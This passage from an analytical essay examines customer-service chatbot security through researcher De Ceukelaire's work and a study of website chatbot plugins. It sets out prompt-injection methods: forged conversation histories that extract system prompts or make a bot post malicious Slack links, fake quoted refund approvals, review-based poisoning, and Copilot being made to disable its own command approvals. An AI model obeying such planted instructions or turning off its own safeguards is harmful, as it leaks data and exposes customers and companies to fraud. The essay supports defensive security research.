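In the identity, verification and parsing failures, the LLM mainly gives attackers a convenient way in. Before such agents, an attacker might have needed to find a form that passed an address to the database without checking it. An agent accepts free text by design and may have access to profiles, bills and payments at once, so the same mistake can expose much more. The attacks on the inbox and the knowledge base depend more on the model, because most of them need software that carries out requests written in plain English.

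Better models would help with only some of these failures. Claude Opus 5's resistance to planted instructions would help against a hostile forum comment or an email that asks for a passcode, but not against a phone line that allows unlimited guesses. It also wouldn't help if the database returned the wrong customer's profile, because even a model that followed its instructions perfectly would read the profile out.

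## Why does he think companies are exposed, and does other evidence agree?

De Ceukelaire puts more blame on how companies adopt AI than on the models. In 2023 he told PYMNTS that every experimental technology goes through a hype cycle, and that many companies now had an AI budget and tended to get overconfident. By 2025 his worry was more specific. Companies "want to outsource as much as possible to AI", he told Computing, so they connect their support bots to customer data and to software that carries out requests.

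Companies that trust a chatbot too much give it more access, and that access makes their overconfidence more harmful. A shoe shop that trusts its bot too much will let it issue refunds as well as explain the returns policy, and then its mistakes can cost money. De Ceukelaire also thinks companies have too little to lose. He said their typical attitude to security is "we'll pay the fine and move on". Before Belgium changed its law, he had emailed more than a hundred companies about flaws. He told PYMNTS that some of them made billions but didn't reply when he warned them that their customers' data was exposed.

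He gave neither interviewer any figures on how many companies behave like this. Other researchers have since measured parts of it.

### Abuseware

Some of the risk comes from functions that work as their makers intended. De Ceukelaire calls the malicious use of such functions "abuseware". In his example, a scammer makes a Google Form and invites the victim to fill it in, and Google sends the invitation from its own domain. A mail filter that would have caught the scammer's own email is less likely to block one from Google. Google has no bug to fix, and removing the invitations would make the product less useful.

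A similar attack sent his phishing message in a chat transcript from a company's own support address, although it also needed a faulty check on the sender. A bot that writes free text can be abused in more ways than a form can. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) reports that criminals have already hijacked companies' cloud-based LLMs and resold access to them. If the shoe shop's bot will also write computer code for anyone who asks, strangers can use it for programming at the shop's expense.

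### Ten thousand websites

Kaya and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, provide the best independent evidence on how companies set up their chatbots. They studied 17 plugins, ready-made add-ons that let website owners add a chatbot that runs on a commercial LLM with little or no programming. They found 10,417 sites with one of these plugins in a snapshot of the web from August 2024. By April 2025 there were 17,474.

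Many of the owners seem more neglectful than overconfident. The researchers visited 200 of the sites at random and found a visible chatbot on 162. Of those chatbots, 37 didn't work, including 13 that had used up their OpenAI allowance. An owner who hasn't noticed that a bot is broken is unlikely to notice an attack on it.

The most serious flaw let visitors alter the record of the conversation. An LLM doesn't remember a chat between messages, so the software sends it the whole conversation each time and labels each message as the site's instructions, the model's earlier reply, or the user's words. AI companies train their models to give the site's instructions the most authority. Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 sites, kept the record in the visitor's browser and didn't check whether the visitor had changed it. An attacker could therefore insert a fake instruction from the site or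 a reply the model had never given.

Forged histories made attacks three to eight times more effective. Kaya and colleagues tried the method on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, asking each bot to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the site's owner. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, and a forged instruction worked on 56%.

They then built a simulated sales bot for water bottles and ran it on 11 models. The bot could post notifications in the company's Slack, and the attacker wanted it to post a malicious link in a channel that all the staff could see. Claude Sonnet 4 never posted the link when the attacker typed the instruction as an ordinary message, but it always did when the attacker forged the instruction as one of the model's own earlier replies and the software mislabelled it as such. The three Gemini models posted the link even in response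 to an ordinary message. Stricter instructions from the site's owner stopped most attempts to make the bots write code, but they didn't prevent this misuse of the Slack tool.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an email version of the same trick. The attacker types a fake quoted reply in which the support team approves a $4,200 refund. The helpdesk software displays it as a real message from the team, and the agent treats the refund as approved.

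The study is also relevant to De Ceukelaire's use of forum comments to plant false information in a knowledge base. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could collect text from the owner's website without separating the owner's words from those of strangers, and seven gave the collected text the same authority as the owner's instructions. To test this in practice, the researchers picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Thirty-six displayed customer reviews on their product pages, and 13 of the bots repeated details from those reviews when asked. The researchers planted nothing, so 13% is the share of shops where an attack through a review was possible. They think it is an underestimate, because they asked each bot at most five questions and some refused to discuss other customers. But all 100 shops used the same plugin, so the figure may not hold for online shops in general.

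Owners had little chance of spotting the forged messages, because none of the eight plugins with the history flaw showed them in the owner's dashboard. After the researchers reported the problem, the maker of the most popular plugin fixed it. The maker of the second most popular one added a warning to its logs but left the flaw in place.

These results support De Ceukelaire's view that companies put chatbots online without securing them, but give less support to his claim that companies hand over as much work as possible. The most popular plugin began to offer tools in February 2025. Two months later, the researchers found 144 chatbots with a tool switched on, about 2% of the sites that used the plugin. Only 42 had tools that the owners had built themselves, for jobs such as tracking orders. However, the feature was still new, and these were mostly small organisations. Kaya and colleagues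 left out the systems that larger companies buy, such as Zendesk and Intercom, because they judged those systems generally less prone to these flaws. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so attacks may succeed less often against current ones, but a better model doesn't fix a plugin that lets visitors rewrite the conversation.

### Eurostar's chatbot

Eurostar, a large train operator, made a similar mistake. In 2025 Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners examined the chatbot on Eurostar's website under the company's published scheme for reporting flaws. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes four weaknesses. The website sent the whole conversation with every message, but Eurostar's filter checked only the newest one, so Donald could send a harmless message and rewrite the earlier ones. After bypassing the filter, he used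 prompt injection to make the bot reveal its system prompt and the name of its underlying model. He could also make it answer with web code, which his browser then displayed as part of the page. The server also didn't properly check the identification numbers of conversations and messages.

Donald got no other customer's data. Eurostar said that the bot had never been connected to customer accounts, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. The blogger mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing LLMs, argues that most of the findings therefore weren't vulnerabilities, because a vulnerability must let someone cross a security boundary and do demonstrable harm, such as reading another customer's bookings. The blogger adds that LLMs normally say odd things when a user prompts them to, and that some AI companies publish their system prompts anyway. The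 blogger accepts that the web code was a real bug, but rates its severity as low because Donald had shown it only in his own browser.

That is a fair description of the bot as it was. Donald himself wrote that the issues weren't desperately serious, and that the bigger risk would come once the chatbot could access personal data or account details. De Ceukelaire makes the same argument about access. A mistake in the same filter would have been much more serious if the bot could change tickets.

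Researchers got further with Lena, the support chatbot of the computer maker Lenovo. They combined prompt injection with a web flaw in the chatbot in a way that could steal session cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to a website. Someone who steals one can often use the account without a password. The OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents, adds that Lenovo has fixed the flaw.

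Even companies that specialise in AI have shipped agents with such flaws. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on flaws in AI products. Willison (2025) recounts in *The Summer of Johann* that by the middle of the month Rehberger had covered ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules and several others. One attack made Copilot edit its own settings so that it no longer asked the user before running commands. Many of the makers hadn't fixed the flaws within the 90 or 120 days that Rehberger gave them. Willison suspects that the fixes would have made the products much less useful, which might also explain some "Won't Fix" decisions like the one on De Ceukelaire's Chrome report. Most of these products were agents for programmers, so the reports are indirect evidence about customer service, but they make it harder to blame the problem on inexperienced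 website owners.

### His forecasts

In 2025 De Ceukelaire expected that ordinary users would get bots to refund airline tickets or give away gift cards just by asking. He thought this would happen in 2026 or 2027, depending on how quickly companies connected the bots to their systems. The biggest case so far involved Instagram account takeovers rather than refunds or gift cards. In March 2026 Meta announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, including password resets. Attackers began using it to take over Instagram accounts on 17 April, and Meta found out on 31 May. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. Attackers defaced accounts including that of the Obama White House.

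The method needed very little skill. In a video described in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the attacker gave the bot a username and an email address and asked it to link the two. The bot sent a code to the new address, and the attacker used the code to reset the password. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attackers also connected through a server near the victim's home town, and that they said the method failed on accounts that required a second proof of identity at login.

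Ian Goldin, a researcher at the network company Lumen, compared the bot to a helpful human employee whom a caller can trick. Meta gave a different explanation in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska. It wrote that the support tool had worked properly, but that a bug in separate code left the system without a proper check that the email address belonged to the account. Meta has an interest in defending its tool, but the video fits this explanation, since the attacker succeeded with an ordinary request, without arguing with the bot or tricking it into breaking a rule. De Ceukelaire was right that plain language would be enough, and the failure closely resembles the missing checks he presented two months later.

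Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a case from February 2026 that comes closer to what he predicted, but it relies on a single Reddit post, which is weak evidence that the case happened. According to the post, a customer spent an hour talking a small British shop's chatbot up to an 80% discount and placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The bot made up a discount code, but the shop's system rejected it, so the customer paid a deposit and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. If this did happen, the customer persuaded the bot but didn't get the discount, because the bot couldn't create a valid code.

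Companies can also lose money when nobody manipulates the bot. A BMW dealer in Toronto withdrew its chatbot's excessive offer for a customer's car, then honoured it after the press took an interest, according to OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026). In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Hinojosa thinks courts should hold businesses to their bots' promises when a customer could reasonably believe them. A customer who spent an hour pressuring a bot into a promise would struggle to show that.

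His forecast about refunds and gift cards is therefore unconfirmed, with a year left. The $4,200 refund in his article isn't evidence for it, because the company in that example is invented.

Later evidence gives less support to his scepticism about AI as a security tool. In 2023 he told PYMNTS that he didn't expect a definitive AI solution against hackers soon, and that in the short term AI might cause more problems than it fixed. AI has since become good at finding ways into computer systems, but that doesn't show it can keep attackers out, which is what he doubted.

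### What he sells and what he leaves out

De Ceukelaire's employer, Intigriti, profits when others worry about AI. Its *Human ingenuity fuels security research. AI makes it more necessary* advertises bug bounties for AI systems, focused tests before a launch and live hacking events. The article on customer service agents ends by inviting readers to try the platform's public programmes. This gives him and his employer a reason to publicise the agents that failed, though it doesn't make the findings false.

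The $50,000 in bounties is the best answer to this, because the companies that paid, though unnamed, had accepted his reports.

De Ceukelaire's tests can't show how common the problems are. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't report how many agents he tested or how many resisted. Breaking eight agents out of ten would suggest a far more common problem than breaking eight out of two hundred. He also chooses features that look likely to fail, so even a full count wouldn't describe the average company. Kaya and colleagues' random samples are more useful for estimating how common the problems are, although they cover a different part of the market.

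### His remedies

De Ceukelaire wants every user affected by a breach to have the right to a full technical report on how it happened, without names or blame. He told Computing that people can only learn from failures if companies share them, and that a public account would hurt a company's reputation in a way that a fine doesn't. The Meta case supports his first point. Early coverage suggested that hackers had manipulated a chatbot, but in its letter to the authorities, Meta pointed to a missing check, which other companies can look for in their own systems. However, Meta planned to tell users only that the incident had happened and how to protect their accounts. A full report could help attackers if other companies still had the same flaw, so the timing would matter.

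He would also teach the basics of hacking in school. He argues that developers would then write safer code, more people would recognise fraud, and well-meaning hackers would outnumber criminals. He points to Hack the Government, a Belgian event at which invited hackers look for flaws in government applications. They found many, which shows that inviting hackers works, but not that school lessons would reduce crime. Chatbots also complicate the argument because people can manipulate them without training.

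The third remedy already exists in Belgium. Since February 2023, the law there has protected people who test a system in good faith without the owner's permission. De Ceukelaire, who was convicted under the old rules, called this a world first. Testers must not intend harm and may do only what is necessary to confirm the flaw. They must promptly report it to the organisation and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, and they need the Centre's consent before they publish. Intigriti stands to gain from such laws. De Ceukelaire told PYMNTS that it had more than 3,000 registered hackers in Belgium and could help companies prepare.

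Companies may still ignore or accuse testers who have legal protection. Eurostar had invited reports, yet it left Donald's unanswered for weeks and at one point suggested that his firm was attempting blackmail. Rules for testers can also limit what they can prove. Donald's critic wanted to see him reach another customer's data, but noted that trying this would have been outside the scope of the test. Someone testing the shoe shop's bot can partly get around this limit by opening two accounts and trying to reach one from the other.
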